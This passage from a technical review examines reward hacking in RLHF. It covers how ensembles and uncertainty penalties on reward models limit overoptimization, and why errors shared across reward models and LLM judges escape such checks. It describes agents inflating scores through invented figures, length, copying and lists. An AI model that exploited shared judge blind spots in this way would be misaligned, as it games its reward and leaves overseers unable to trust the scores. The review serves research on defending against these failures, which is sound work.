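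The agent has to be very pessimistic to keep the sinister version in the set. The probability it assigns to the true model has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its starting value, and the sinister version's probability stays in a fixed ratio to the true model's. If the sinister version starts with probability p, a β above 1 − δ·p is therefore enough to keep it in the set with probability at least 1 − δ. If p is one in a million and δ is 5%, that threshold is 0.99999995.

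No existing system can do this computation, and a practical human model meets neither condition. Five reward models are a tiny class, and a person's actual judgement is almost certainly not one of them. Most training runs also have no mentor who can take over when the worst case looks bad. The idea of relying on precedent still applies, but it does not guard against harmful actions that the mentor has already taken or the labellers have already approved, because those count as familiar.

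### Exploits made of familiar parts

A reward model can overrate an agent's answers even when they resemble its training data. Labelled data contain many long answers, confident statements, apologies, bullet points and expressions of agreement with the user. If labellers preferred these on average, the reward model learns to score them highly, and an agent can combine them in answers that look ordinary. The long answers that Gao and colleagues saw resulted from a preference in the data, and only the most extreme ones were unlike anything there.

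Suppose labellers had no time to check summaries against the source and preferred those with precise figures. The preference data would then contain thousands of summaries with precise figures, many of them preferred. If an agent invents a figure and states it in the usual way, the summary's embedding is close to those of the labelled summaries, so the AdvPO bound is small. The distance from the starting model's answers is also small if that model often quoted figures, and the KL penalty is small because the invented figure takes up only a few words. Collecting ten times as many comparisons from the same hurried labellers would reduce the uncertainty without correcting the score.

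## How much exploitation have cautious scores prevented?

A cautious score protects against a judge model's errors only when it penalises them, so only experiments can show how much it helps. Coste and colleagues ran the first such experiments on language models in 2023, and researchers who propose new defences still tend to use theirs as the baseline.

### The first test on language models

The agent was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open language models. It wrote pairs of answers to a set of instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, trained on human preferences, labelled the better answer in each pair. For each ensemble, Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the resulting 46,000 comparisons, changing only the random seed. They trained ensembles at three model sizes (7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters), with clean labels and again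 with 25% of the labels flipped. The reward models were 60–75% accurate on held-out labels.

Best-of-n sampled up to 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 prompts, which corresponds to about 8.4 nats of KL divergence. Generating and rescoring those answers took about 700 hours on an A100 GPU. PPO ran for 3,000 steps. The baseline was the average result of optimizing against each of the five reward models alone.

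With 44-million-parameter reward models, best-of-n sampling with any of the ensemble scores reached a final gold score about 30% above the baseline when the labels were clean, and about 75% above it when a quarter of them were flipped. The minimum and the variance penalty never overoptimized, but with noisy labels the mean's gold score rose and then began to fall. With clean labels, Coste and colleagues found it hard to produce overoptimization with the amount of best-of-n sampling they could run, so most of the 30% must come from choosing better answers throughout rather than from preventing a fall.

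Overoptimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, agents trained on the minimum or the variance penalty still overoptimized, though less than the others did. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped this with no notable loss of gold score. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 0.2, and the gold score was much lower because the agent could hardly move from its starting policy. When the team extended the runs with the small penalty to 10,000 steps, the gold score of the cautious agents stayed close to its best value.

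With noisy labels, the variance across the five reward models grew by only about 20% during training on the variance-penalised score, much less than during training on the mean. This supports the explanation that the cautious score kept the agent away from answers the reward models disagreed about. Ensembles of four reward models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and adding a fifth model helped little.

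### How large the gains were

The 75% figure is hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward model trained on preferences is arbitrary. If one agent averages 0.8 on the gold model and another averages 1.4, the second scores 75% higher. Adding one point to every gold score would leave every comparison between responses unchanged, but it would shrink the gain to 33%.

Win rates don't have this problem. Coste and colleagues also counted how often the gold model scored the ensemble's answer above the answer from a single reward model, where 50% means no difference. For best-of-n with 44-million-parameter reward models and noisy labels, the win rate was 57.8% for the mean, 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the variance penalty. The mean had started to overoptimize, but at n = 12,500 this had cost it almost nothing. The other two sizes, also with noisy labels, show a difference between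 best-of-n and reinforcement learning:

| Reward model size | Optimization | Mean: win rate (%) | Variance penalty: win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-n | 57.7 | 61.3 |
| 7 million | PPO | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-n | 72.3 | 73.8 |
| 1.3 billion | PPO | 56.2 | 63.1 |

In best-of-n, averaging gave most of the benefit. In reinforcement learning, the variance penalty added 7 to 8 points, about twice the standard deviation across the single reward models used for comparison. One would expect this if caution matters most far from the labelled answers, since best-of-n only chooses among answers the agent already gives, while reinforcement learning can make rare answers common.

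The label noise also suited the method. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, the better answer still wins three comparisons out of four. Models that see the flipped labels in different orders will probably fit them differently, so averaging the models can cancel part of the error. But real labellers often err in the same direction, for example by preferring longer answers, and every model trained on their labels learns the same bias.

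One of the printed examples shows that factual errors remained. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the agent trained on a single reward model wrote a long answer that kept calling the airport a major hub. The agents trained on the minimum and the variance penalty didn't repeat themselves like this, but they placed Seattle–Tacoma airport 43 and 70 miles from the city. It is about 14 miles from the centre, so the repetitive answer's figure of 10 miles was closer.

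### Cheaper ensembles

Coste and colleagues argue that an ensemble takes less compute to build than a larger reward model, because it only requires fine-tuning several copies of a pretrained model. But the developer still has to store and run every copy while training the agent. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) identify this burden as the main practical obstacle, and they cite work by Zhai and colleagues that reduces it by building the ensemble from LoRA adapters.

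Adapters save memory and training time because the ensemble members share one large network. But each member changes the computation in every layer, so each answer still needs one pass through the network per member.

Weight averaging also removes the cost of running several models. A developer trains several reward models from the same pretrained network, averages their parameters and uses the single model that results. Afrin and Shihab count this method, which Ramé and colleagues published in 2024 under the name WARM, among the ensemble defences. For linear heads on a shared frozen network, it is identical to the mean rule, because

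((θ₁ + θ₂)/2)·z = (θ₁·z + θ₂·z)/2.

Averaging the weights of whole networks only approximates averaging their outputs, and only if the parameters haven't moved far apart. Merging the models also leaves a single score, so the developer can no longer take a minimum or subtract a variance. If the pattern in the win rates above holds generally, weight averaging should do nearly as well as a cautious ensemble in best-of-n and fall behind it in reinforcement learning.

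### A retest on summaries

Most of the 2026 methods use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead of PPO. GRPO draws several answers to each prompt, scores them and gives each an advantage, which is its score minus the group's average. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. The original version also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, but a variant called Dr.GRPO doesn't.

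Ono and colleagues used Dr.GRPO to compare several defences, including a three-member ensemble with an uncertainty penalty. The agents were Pythia and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, and their tasks were to summarize Reddit posts and follow instructions. The truth signal was an 8-billion-parameter reward model for the smallest agents in each family and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones. The table shows how often, in percent, the truth signal rated the agent's answer above a reference answer. The last column shows their own method, which the next part explains.

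| Task and agent | Before reinforcement learning | One reward model | Three-member ensemble | AdvPO | Sign-robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
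| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

On summaries, the ensemble did worse than a single reward model in all four settings, by 7 to 26 points, and the smallest agent trained with it ended up worse than before training. On instructions, the ensemble did better than a single reward model. It kept training from making the agent worse, but the agent learned nothing useful and ended up about where it had started.

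The ensemble's members were smaller than the single reward model, to keep the total size comparable, but this did not cause the poor result, since three full-size members scored 5.9% with the smallest agent. Using three members instead of five may have hurt, given the gap Coste and colleagues saw between three and four, but it can hardly explain a fall below the starting point. Several of the ensemble's results for the larger agents also come from a single run. Still, the original ensemble's benefit did not carry over reliably to the retest's different task and training algorithm. Eisenstein and colleagues, who worked with human preference data, also reached a less favourable conclusion than the 2023 experiment.

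### Discounting unreliable advantages

Ono and colleagues start from the fact that the sign of an advantage decides whether training reinforces an answer or suppresses it. They ask how much the reward model's final layer would have to change for the sign to flip. If h is an answer's embedding, h̄ the average embedding in its group and A its advantage, the smallest such change has size

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

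An answer with a small advantage and an unusual embedding has a small Δ, so a small change could flip the sign of its advantage. The method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, which gives the least favourable advantage that any change of size ε could produce. Suppose two answers have an advantage of 1, and their embeddings lie 2 and 10 units from the group's average. Their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1. At ε = 0.2, the first advantage shrinks to 0.6 and the second becomes −1, so training suppresses the second answer as strongly as it would otherwise have reinforced it. The developer sets ε indirectly, by choosing the share of answers in each batch whose advantage should flip sign.

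The method needs only one reward model and none of its training data, and each training step took no longer than with plain Dr.GRPO. However, Δ does not measure missing data, because it treats all directions of change to the weights alike, whereas the Laplace approximation allows large changes only in directions that the comparisons did not settle. If the reward model has firmly learned a habit from the labels, such as rewarding precise figures, an answer that exploits the habit can have a large advantage and an ordinary embedding, which will make its Δ large.

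The smallest agent's win rate on summaries was 60.0%, against 21.0% for plain Dr.GRPO. An unrelated judge, Google's Gemma 3 27B, gave the same order, with 43.7% against 13.3%. Late in training, the reward model agreed with the gold model on about 60% of comparisons between the agent's own answers, whereas under plain Dr.GRPO that agreement fell towards 50%, which is chance.

Much of the improvement comes from avoiding a late collapse. The plain agent reached 55.8% at its best point during training, compared with 62.1% for the sign-robust one, so stopping at the right moment would have recovered most of the gap, but finding that moment requires the true score. Retraining the reward model as the agent changed was nearly as effective as using sign-robust advantages, at 57.6%, and combining the two reached 62.3%. The KL penalty was still needed. When its weight was only 0.001, the gold score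 collapsed with and without the sign-robust advantages.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, also shrink unreliable advantages, but they estimate reliability from how well the reward model predicts held-out ratings:

1. The reward model learns to predict several quantiles of the rating an answer would get. The median is its score.
2. On ratings held out from training, the method counts how many neighbouring gaps between quantiles it takes to cover the actual rating, and finds the number that covers 90% of cases.
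3. For a new answer, the shortest run of that many gaps becomes its interval. A wide interval means an uncertain score.

This is a form of conformal prediction, which guarantees that the intervals cover the true rating at least 90% of the time on average, without assuming any particular distribution. The guarantee holds only if new answers resemble the held-out ones, as a random sample from the same source would. An agent that searches for high scores breaks that condition, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift in the answers could make the intervals unreliable.

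The interval's width gives a noise variance N for each answer, and the method estimates the variance S of true quality in the group by subtracting the average noise from the observed variance. It then multiplies each advantage by S/(S + N). An answer whose noise variance equals S keeps half its advantage, and one with nine times as much keeps a tenth. (The formula divides the interval's full width by 1.645. For Gaussian noise, the half-width would be right, so it doubles the noise's standard deviation.)

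In their example, a user asks for a brief tip. A good short answer scores 8 and a padded one scores 20, with a group average of 9. Standard GRPO gives them advantages of −0.15 and +1.66. A wide interval would shrink the padded answer's advantage, but its full score would still count toward the group average. The good answer would therefore stay below average, and training would still make it less likely.

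Pan and colleagues tested their method's predictions on three sets of rated answers. They kept the half of each set with the narrowest intervals and measured how much of the variation in ratings the scores explained. Their method explained 54%, 79% and 98.5%, compared with 53%, 77% and 95.5% for the best competing method on each set and 40%, 63% and 88% for an ordinary deep ensemble. They claim in the abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but they don't train an agent in the reported experiments and leave online training to future work. This is evidence that the uncertainty estimates are good on ordinary answers, but it doesn't show how they behave when an agent is optimized against them.

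### A 93.6% reduction in a gridworld

A much larger effect appears in Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*. The method divides an action's estimated value by its uncertainty instead of subtracting a penalty:

J = μ / (1 + λ(α·σ_m + β·σ_h)).

Here μ is the average of five value estimates, σ_m their standard deviation, and σ_h the standard deviation of ratings from three simulated annotators. The other letters are weights that the developer chooses.

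If μ is negative, dividing moves it closer to zero, so uncertainty raises the score. An action with an estimate of −4 and a divisor of 2 ends up at −2, ahead of a well-understood action at −3. Singha proves that the score never rises with uncertainty, but only for positive estimates. Since reward models have an arbitrary zero, a developer would first have to shift the scores to make them positive, and the size of the shift would change how strongly the method penalises uncertainty.

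The 93.6% comes from a grid of 10 by 10 squares. The agent should reach a goal worth 10 points, but it also gets 4 points each time it visits one of three trap squares, which the designer wants it to avoid. In the last 100 episodes, a standard learning algorithm (DQN) visited the traps about 4,290 times, or 43 times per episode, and the cautious agent visited them 274 times. Other methods that limit policy changes or lower uncertain values did no better than DQN.

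The cautious agent's average reward was 1.23, against 166 for DQN. Singha says the low figure is intended, because the agent no longer collects trap rewards. But reaching the goal in every episode would earn 10 points before any deductions, so the figures don't show that the agent still did its task. An agent that stood still would also have made no trap visits. The paper's comparison of grid sizes gives 141 baseline visits on the same 10 by 10 grid, about a thirtieth of the DQN count, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The result shows that the formula can steer a small agent away from squares where the uncertainty is high. The experiment used no language model or human judgements, so it is weak evidence about reward models for text.

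### Six rules on the same answers

The studies above differ in tasks, models and training methods, so they can't show which aggregation rule is best. Afrin and Shihab compared six rules on the same answers. A 360-million-parameter language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems, and five judges scored them all. The true measure of quality was whether the final answer was correct. The rules were the mean, the minimum and an uncertainty penalty, all discussed earlier, plus the best single judge, a weighted average that gives less weight to judges with large or overlapping errors, and CARE, which is meant to estimate and remove hidden factors that several judges share. Afrin and Shihab used separate problems to tune the rules that had adjustable settings, which left 120 problems for the test.

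| Rule | Correct answers chosen, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
| CARE | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Uncertainty penalty | 13 |
| Covariance weighting | 13 |

No rule clearly beat the mean. The 95% interval for the cautious rules' advantage over the mean runs from −1.7 to +4.2 percentage points, so a modest benefit remains possible. A correct answer was available for 44 of the 120 problems, and even the best rules selected a wrong answer for most of those 44.

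Using more judges did help. The mean of all five chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did on average (interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also reduced score inflation, the amount by which the winning answer's score exceeds its quality, by 0.107 on the judges' common scale (interval 0.080 to 0.139). The reduction in inflation is much better established than the gain in quality. The minimum and the uncertainty penalty had no advantage on inflation either, since covariance weighting was the only rule that did no worse than the mean.

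These results match the best-of-n win rates from 2023, where averaging gave nearly all the benefit. Neither set of results settles whether caution helps in reinforcement learning, where it gave a clear gain in the 2023 experiment and a loss in the retest on summaries. The optimization here was also mild, since best of 32 amounts to only 2.5 nats, and the rules might perform differently under a stronger search.

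### How far the evidence reaches

The table collects the main tests of cautious scoring, including those from earlier sections.

| Study | Evaluator | Truth signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | Five reward models, up to 1.3B parameters | 7B reward model | Cautious rules ended overoptimization in best-of-n, and in PPO with a small KL penalty |
| Yang and colleagues | 70M reward model with Laplace uncertainty | 7B reward model | Penalty reduced the late fall in best-of-n |
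| Zhang and colleagues | 7B reward model with AdvPO | 13B reward model, then GPT-4 with human labellers | Gold score stayed high; 31% wins and 20% losses against PPO in chat |
| Miao and colleagues | InfoRM with a distance penalty | GPT-4 | Beat reward-model ensembles in the main comparisons |
| Ono and colleagues, ensemble | Three reward models | 8B reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano | Worse than one reward model on summaries, better on instructions |
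| Ono and colleagues, sign-robust training | One reward model | 8B reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano | Best in five of six settings, with small gains for some larger agents |
| Pan and colleagues | One reward model with calibrated intervals | Existing ratings | Better predictions on confident answers; no agent trained |
| Singha | Five value estimates and three simulated annotators | Programmed traps | 93.6% fewer trap visits, with very low reward |
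| Afrin and Shihab | Five judges | Correct final answers | Less score inflation, slightly better choices, no rule clearly above the mean |

Only Zhang and colleagues had people rate the trained agent's answers, and they also used GPT-4's ratings. Most of the other studies treat a larger model's scores as the true quality. This lets them measure a fall in quality, but they also count any error the larger model shares with the reward models as quality, so an agent could exploit that error undetected.

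The researchers also used the truth signal to tune their methods. For each rule, Coste and colleagues chose the KL weight with the best final gold score, and Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by win rate on the evaluation prompts. A developer without a gold model would have to pay people to rate answers at each setting, or guess. The published gains are therefore closer to what a well-tuned method can achieve than to what a developer should expect on a first attempt.

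These experiments differ most from the systems that companies deploy in 2026 in model size. Most of the agents had between 1 and 7 billion parameters, and they wrote single short answers. The experiments didn't cover agents that work for hours with tools or reason at length before answering. When Ono and colleagues varied the agent's size within the Pythia family, their method's benefit on summaries fell from 39 points at 1 billion parameters to 8 points at 2.8 billion. At 6.9 billion, in a single run, the win rate was 89.0% with the method and 87.3% without it.

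The margin may have shrunk for several reasons. Ono and colleagues suggest that smaller reward models become inaccurate faster during training and so need protection more, but the 6.9-billion run used a small reward model. The truth signal also changed between model sizes, from the 8-billion reward model to GPT-4.1 Nano, and a win rate near 90% leaves little room for improvement. The remaining errors may also be ones the method can't detect. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations, because finding undetected errors requires a better judge than the one that supplied the truth signal.

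## Does disagreement reveal errors that all the models share?

Suppose the agent in the five-model example finds a third answer, C, which the models score 5.0, 5.1, 4.9, 5.0 and 5.0, although its true quality is 0. C might be a summary built around an invented figure, and the five reward models might all have learned from labellers who liked precise figures.

C beats both A and B under every rule. Its mean is 5.0, against 2.96 for B, and its minimum is 4.9, against 1.9 for A. Each of C's scores is exactly three points above the matching score for A, so the two answers have the same variance, 0.004. A variance penalty therefore deducts the same amount from both, so no value of λ can put C below A.

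So an ensemble's protection depends on how many of the errors an agent can reach are like B's, where one member disagrees, and how many are like C's.

### Shared and individual error

Afrin and Shihab give the clearest account of this, using a simple split. Write member j's score for an answer as

r_j = q + c + u_j,

where q is the answer's true quality, c is an error that all members make on that answer, and u_j is member j's own error. (An error common to every answer to a prompt can be left out, because it doesn't change which answer wins.) Suppose that c and the u_j are independent and average zero over the answers the agent produces. Let σ² be the variance of one member's total error, and let ρ be the share of it that comes from c. Then ρ is also the correlation between any two members' errors. Until now σ² has meant the spread of the scores on one answer. That spread, the disagreement,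 is D from here on.

The error of the mean score is c plus the average of the u_j. The shared part has variance ρσ², and averaging J independent errors divides their variance by J, so

Var(error of the mean) = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/J = σ²·(1/J + ρ·(J − 1)/J).

For the disagreement, subtract the mean score from each member's score. Both q and c cancel, which leaves only u_j minus the average of the u_j. The expected squared distance of J independent draws from their own mean is (J − 1)/J times their variance, so

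E[D] = σ²·(1 − ρ)·(J − 1)/J.

The shared error remains in full in the mean but does not affect the disagreement. The two expressions add up to σ², so for errors of a given size, the less the members disagree, the more error remains in their average.

To see how much an ensemble is worth, ask how many independent judges would give a mean with the same variance. Setting σ²/m equal to the first expression gives the effective number of judges,

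m = J/(1 + (J − 1)·ρ),

which never exceeds 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.6, five judges are worth 1.47 independent ones and a hundred are worth 1.66. Ninety-five more reward models add less than a fifth of a judge.

The same variance limits what a search can exploit. An agent draws K answers and keeps the one with the highest mean score. The winner's overrating can't exceed the largest of the K errors in the mean, z₁ to z_K. If these errors have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance v, then for any positive number s

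E[max z] ≤ (1/s)·log Σ E[exp(s·z_k)] ≤ (log K)/s + s·v/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at s = √(2·log K/v), where it equals √(2v·log K). The table shows this calculation for best of 32, with σ = 1.

| Members | Correlation ρ | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement | Effective judges | Bound on the winner's overrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 2.63 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 | 1.18 |
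| 5 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.47 | 2.17 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.66 | 2.05 |

Using five independent judges instead of one lowers the bound by more than half, but using five correlated judges lowers it by less than a fifth, and increasing their number to a hundred barely lowers it further.

The bound is loose. If all 32 answers are equally good and the errors are Gaussian, the winner's expected overrating is about 1.7 points for the five correlated judges and 0.9 for the five independent ones. Afrin and Shihab also simulated 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and K, with 50,000 prompts each and answers that varied in quality. The selected answer's average overrating never exceeded 56% of the bound.

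Correlation is also an average over answers, so two ensembles with the same ρ can differ in how often all their members are badly wrong at once. An agent searches for those cases.

### Why no statistic of the scores can help

Afrin and Shihab prove that no measure that uses only the scores, even one more sophisticated than the variance, can pick out answers like C.

Take any function h that gives each answer a number and averages zero over the agent's answers to a prompt. Now imagine a second world in which every answer's true quality is q + h, and in which every member's error on it is smaller by h. The scores in that world are

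(q + h) + (e_j − h) = q + e_j,

where e_j is member j's total error. They are the same scores as before. Anything that a developer computes from them is therefore also the same, including the mean, the minimum, the disagreement and the correlations between members across thousands of answers. But the true qualities differ by h, and so does the error of the mean.

In one world, answer C has a true quality of 5, and the five reward models are right to within a tenth of a point. In the other, its true quality is 0, and all five models overrate it by about five points. The second world differs from the first by an h of −5 for C and, if the agent produced 1,000 answers, about +0.005 for each of the other 999.

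The correlation between two members' scores does not reveal shared errors either, because members agree both when they track quality well and when they make the same mistakes. If quality (q) and shared error (c) are independent, the covariance of two members' scores is the variance of q plus the variance of c, and the scores determine only this sum. To separate the two variances, a developer needs evidence about quality from outside the ensemble or an assumption about where shared errors come from. The CARE rule makes such an assumption, and in Afrin and Shihab's test on school mathematics it did no better than the plain mean.

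Disagreement does give a guarantee in one direction. For any single answer with true quality q and mean score r̄,

(1/J)·Σ (r_j − q)² = D + (r̄ − q)².

This follows from writing r_j − q as (r_j − r̄) + (r̄ − q) and squaring, because the cross terms sum to zero. The members' average squared error is therefore at least D, whatever the true quality is. Answer B has a variance of 3.93, so the root-mean-square error of its five scores is at least about two points. For C, the average squared error is at least 0.004, but the variance sets no upper limit on it. If C's true quality is 0, the members' average squared error is 25.

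### Reward models with a common starting point

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether the members of an ensemble disagree where the ensemble is wrong. They made copies of one pretrained language model and gave each a new random final layer. They then fine-tuned the whole of each copy on human comparisons of summaries, using a different random half of the comparisons for each.

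Measuring the error requires knowing the right answer, so Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on all the human comparisons, treated it as an oracle, and used it to generate the labels for the ensembles. This gave them the exact probability that each summary would win. They then ranked the test comparisons by the variance of the members' predictions and by how far the ensemble's prediction was from the oracle's, and compared the two rankings.

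The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement accounted for no more than about 13% of the variation in error. The ensemble's probabilities were still well calibrated on average, so a developer who checked only calibration would have found nothing wrong. The oracle was itself a reward model, so any mistake it shared with the ensemble counted as correct. The link between disagreement and real error may therefore be even weaker.

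Because the link was weak, disagreement did not help in choosing which comparisons to label. From every 16 comparisons, Gleave and Irving selected the one that the ensemble's members disagreed about most. After 4,096 labels, the resulting reward models were no more accurate than ones trained on comparisons picked at random.

They suspect that the members were too alike because they all started from one pretrained model. Since the correlation rose with the number of members, they also suggest that ensembles of thousands might be good enough. The covariance formulas give a reason to doubt that, because the error all the members share doesn't affect their disagreement, however many members there are. The rise from 0.25 to 0.36 may only reflect that more members give a less noisy estimate of the individual errors.

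Ensemble members can share errors from their training labels as well as from pretraining. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and produced a model that copied the opening sentences of the article. The researchers blamed labellers under time pressure, who had preferred copied text as a quick guide to accuracy. Every reward model trained on such labels would learn to reward copying.

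### Five pretraining runs and five surviving exploits

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether ensembles do better when their members differ from pretraining onward. They pretrained the T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Only the random seed changed between the five runs, and it set the initial weights and the sample of web text the model saw. For each task, they then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, giving the 25 reward models per task and size. A "pretrain ensemble" has five members from five different pretraining runs, and a "fine-tune ensemble" has five from the same run.

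The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that stay consistent with their source. The 25 models behaved almost identically on ordinary test data but differed much more on the selected answers. On the first two tasks, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best, at every model size. Reinforcement learning lowered the agreement between reward models further, particularly when the KL penalty was weak.

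An ensemble can use these differences. In best-of-n selection on Reddit summaries, a larger reward model compared the selected summary with one from the unoptimized agent. The selected summary won 85.3% of the time with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model, 87.3% with the mean of a fine-tune ensemble and 90% with the mean of a pretrain ensemble. Compared with the single model, losses fell by about a third with the pretrain ensemble and about a seventh with the fine-tune ensemble.

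Reinforcement learning moved the agent further from where it started, and exploitation became visible as the larger model's score fell while the training score rose. This happened most with single reward models, in many cases with fine-tune ensembles, and least with pretrain ensembles, where it occurred only with the smallest members.

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at what the trained agents were writing. They identified five habits that had grown far beyond anything in the labelled data, even though a pretrain ensemble supplied the score:

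| Task | Habit | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Answers in the form of a list | About 8% of the labelled answers, about 50% after training |
| Reddit summaries | Length | Doubled |
| Reddit summaries | Text copied from the post | Doubled |
| Consistent summaries | Length | Fell rapidly |
| Consistent summaries | Use of figures | Fell rapidly |

The habits have different origins. People slightly preferred summaries that were longer or copied more, so every reward model learned a small but real preference, and training amplified it. Lists were as common among the rejected answers as among the preferred ones, so the labels gave no overall reason to favour them, but most of the reward models still extrapolated in the same direction. The models for the third task learned from labels on whether one text follows from another, and a summary without figures can't get a figure wrong. These models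 were arguably right about consistency, and the mistake was to use consistency as the only measure of a summary.

The members of an ensemble may disagree more and more about such a habit while the ensemble still rewards it. Suppose five reward models add 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10 points for each extra unit of length. At ten extra units they add between 9 and 11 points, but even the lowest score keeps rising with length. The mean minus one standard deviation also keeps rising, by 0.93 points per unit. A variance penalty with λ = 0.5 stops the growth only at 200 extra units, which is far too late if people stop wanting more length after one or two.

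Eisenstein and colleagues offer a similar explanation. Ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between better and worse answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate wrongly in the same way. They expect the same weakness in other methods that don't account for distance from the data, such as Monte Carlo dropout.

This evidence has a gap, because the trained agents in the plots used the ensemble's mean. Three of the five members, used alone, also drove the share of lists to about 50%, and the other two didn't. Taking the minimum of the five members' scores might therefore have limited the list habit, but it would have done less about habits that all five rewarded.

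### Judges from different developers

An ensemble is weakest when its members differ only in their random seeds. A stronger ensemble combines language models from different companies, trained on different data with different methods. Developers often assume that such judges make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions and of 71 models to another 14,042. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer to questions both got wrong. The average was 42% on the first set, where random choice among the wrong options would give 12.7%, and 60% on the second, where it would give 33%.

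Some of this agreement must come from wrong options that are more tempting than others, and people may choose them too. The cause makes little difference for a panel of judges, because a mistake that misleads every judge gets a high score from all of them.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture were more likely to make the same errors. The errors of more accurate models also coincided more, even after allowing for company and architecture. Kim and colleagues also had some models grade others without an answer key. Such a judge marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake, so the judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company.

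Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, which corrects for the fact that two accurate models agree often simply because both are right:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement here is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. If two models are each right 70% of the time on questions with four options, chance agreement is 0.7² + 0.3²/3, or 52%. If they actually agree 76% of the time, κ is 0.5. The full version of κ uses the probabilities that the models give to each option instead of just their top choices. Among the popular models compared, κ rose with capability.

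Goel and colleagues asked nine judges to mark free-text answers from 39 models on hard questions, again without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. This held after controlling for the accuracy of the model being marked, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 rated a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family as 71% correct and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as 67% correct, although their measured accuracies were 41% and 51%. An agent from the same family as a judge can therefore score higher without writing better answers.

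*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. These figures overstate the models' shared blind spots, because the error is the forecast probability minus the outcome and so includes chance in how events turned out. Two forecasters who both gave the true probability of every event would still have perfectly correlated errors.

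The most direct measurement for judges comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The panel had nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that a hundred people had each labelled. The majority of those people set the correct answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, and the formula above then gives

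9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

effective judges. More judges of the same kind could never bring this above about 2.6, and the first five already supplied 1.96. On two other datasets the nine judges were worth 2.35 and 2.48.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best single member on 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Two methods of combining the votes that are more elaborate than a majority vote closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and independent judges on any dataset. A third, which weights judges by how their errors correlate, closed about 21% on one dataset but did worse than the majority vote on another.

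The make-up of the panel mattered little. Judges from different families had correlated errors almost as often as judges from the same family (0.389 against about 0.436), and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. On a set of pairwise preferences, the kind of comparison that reward models learn from, it was 1.99.

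Part of the correlation could come from items that are hard or ambiguous for everybody, since a debatable "correct" answer makes all the judges look wrong. To check this, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, which preserves any correlation due to difficulty, and the average correlation fell to 0.06. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67.

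Afrin and Shihab found even less independence among reward models, where panels of four were equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. But they measured errors against another learned judge, and noise in that judge's scores looks like error shared by the whole panel, so the true number of independent judges is probably higher.

All of these studies used models older than the strongest ones of late 2026. If models' errors keep becoming more alike as the models improve, a panel of newer models will be equivalent to fewer independent votes, but this prediction extrapolates a trend.

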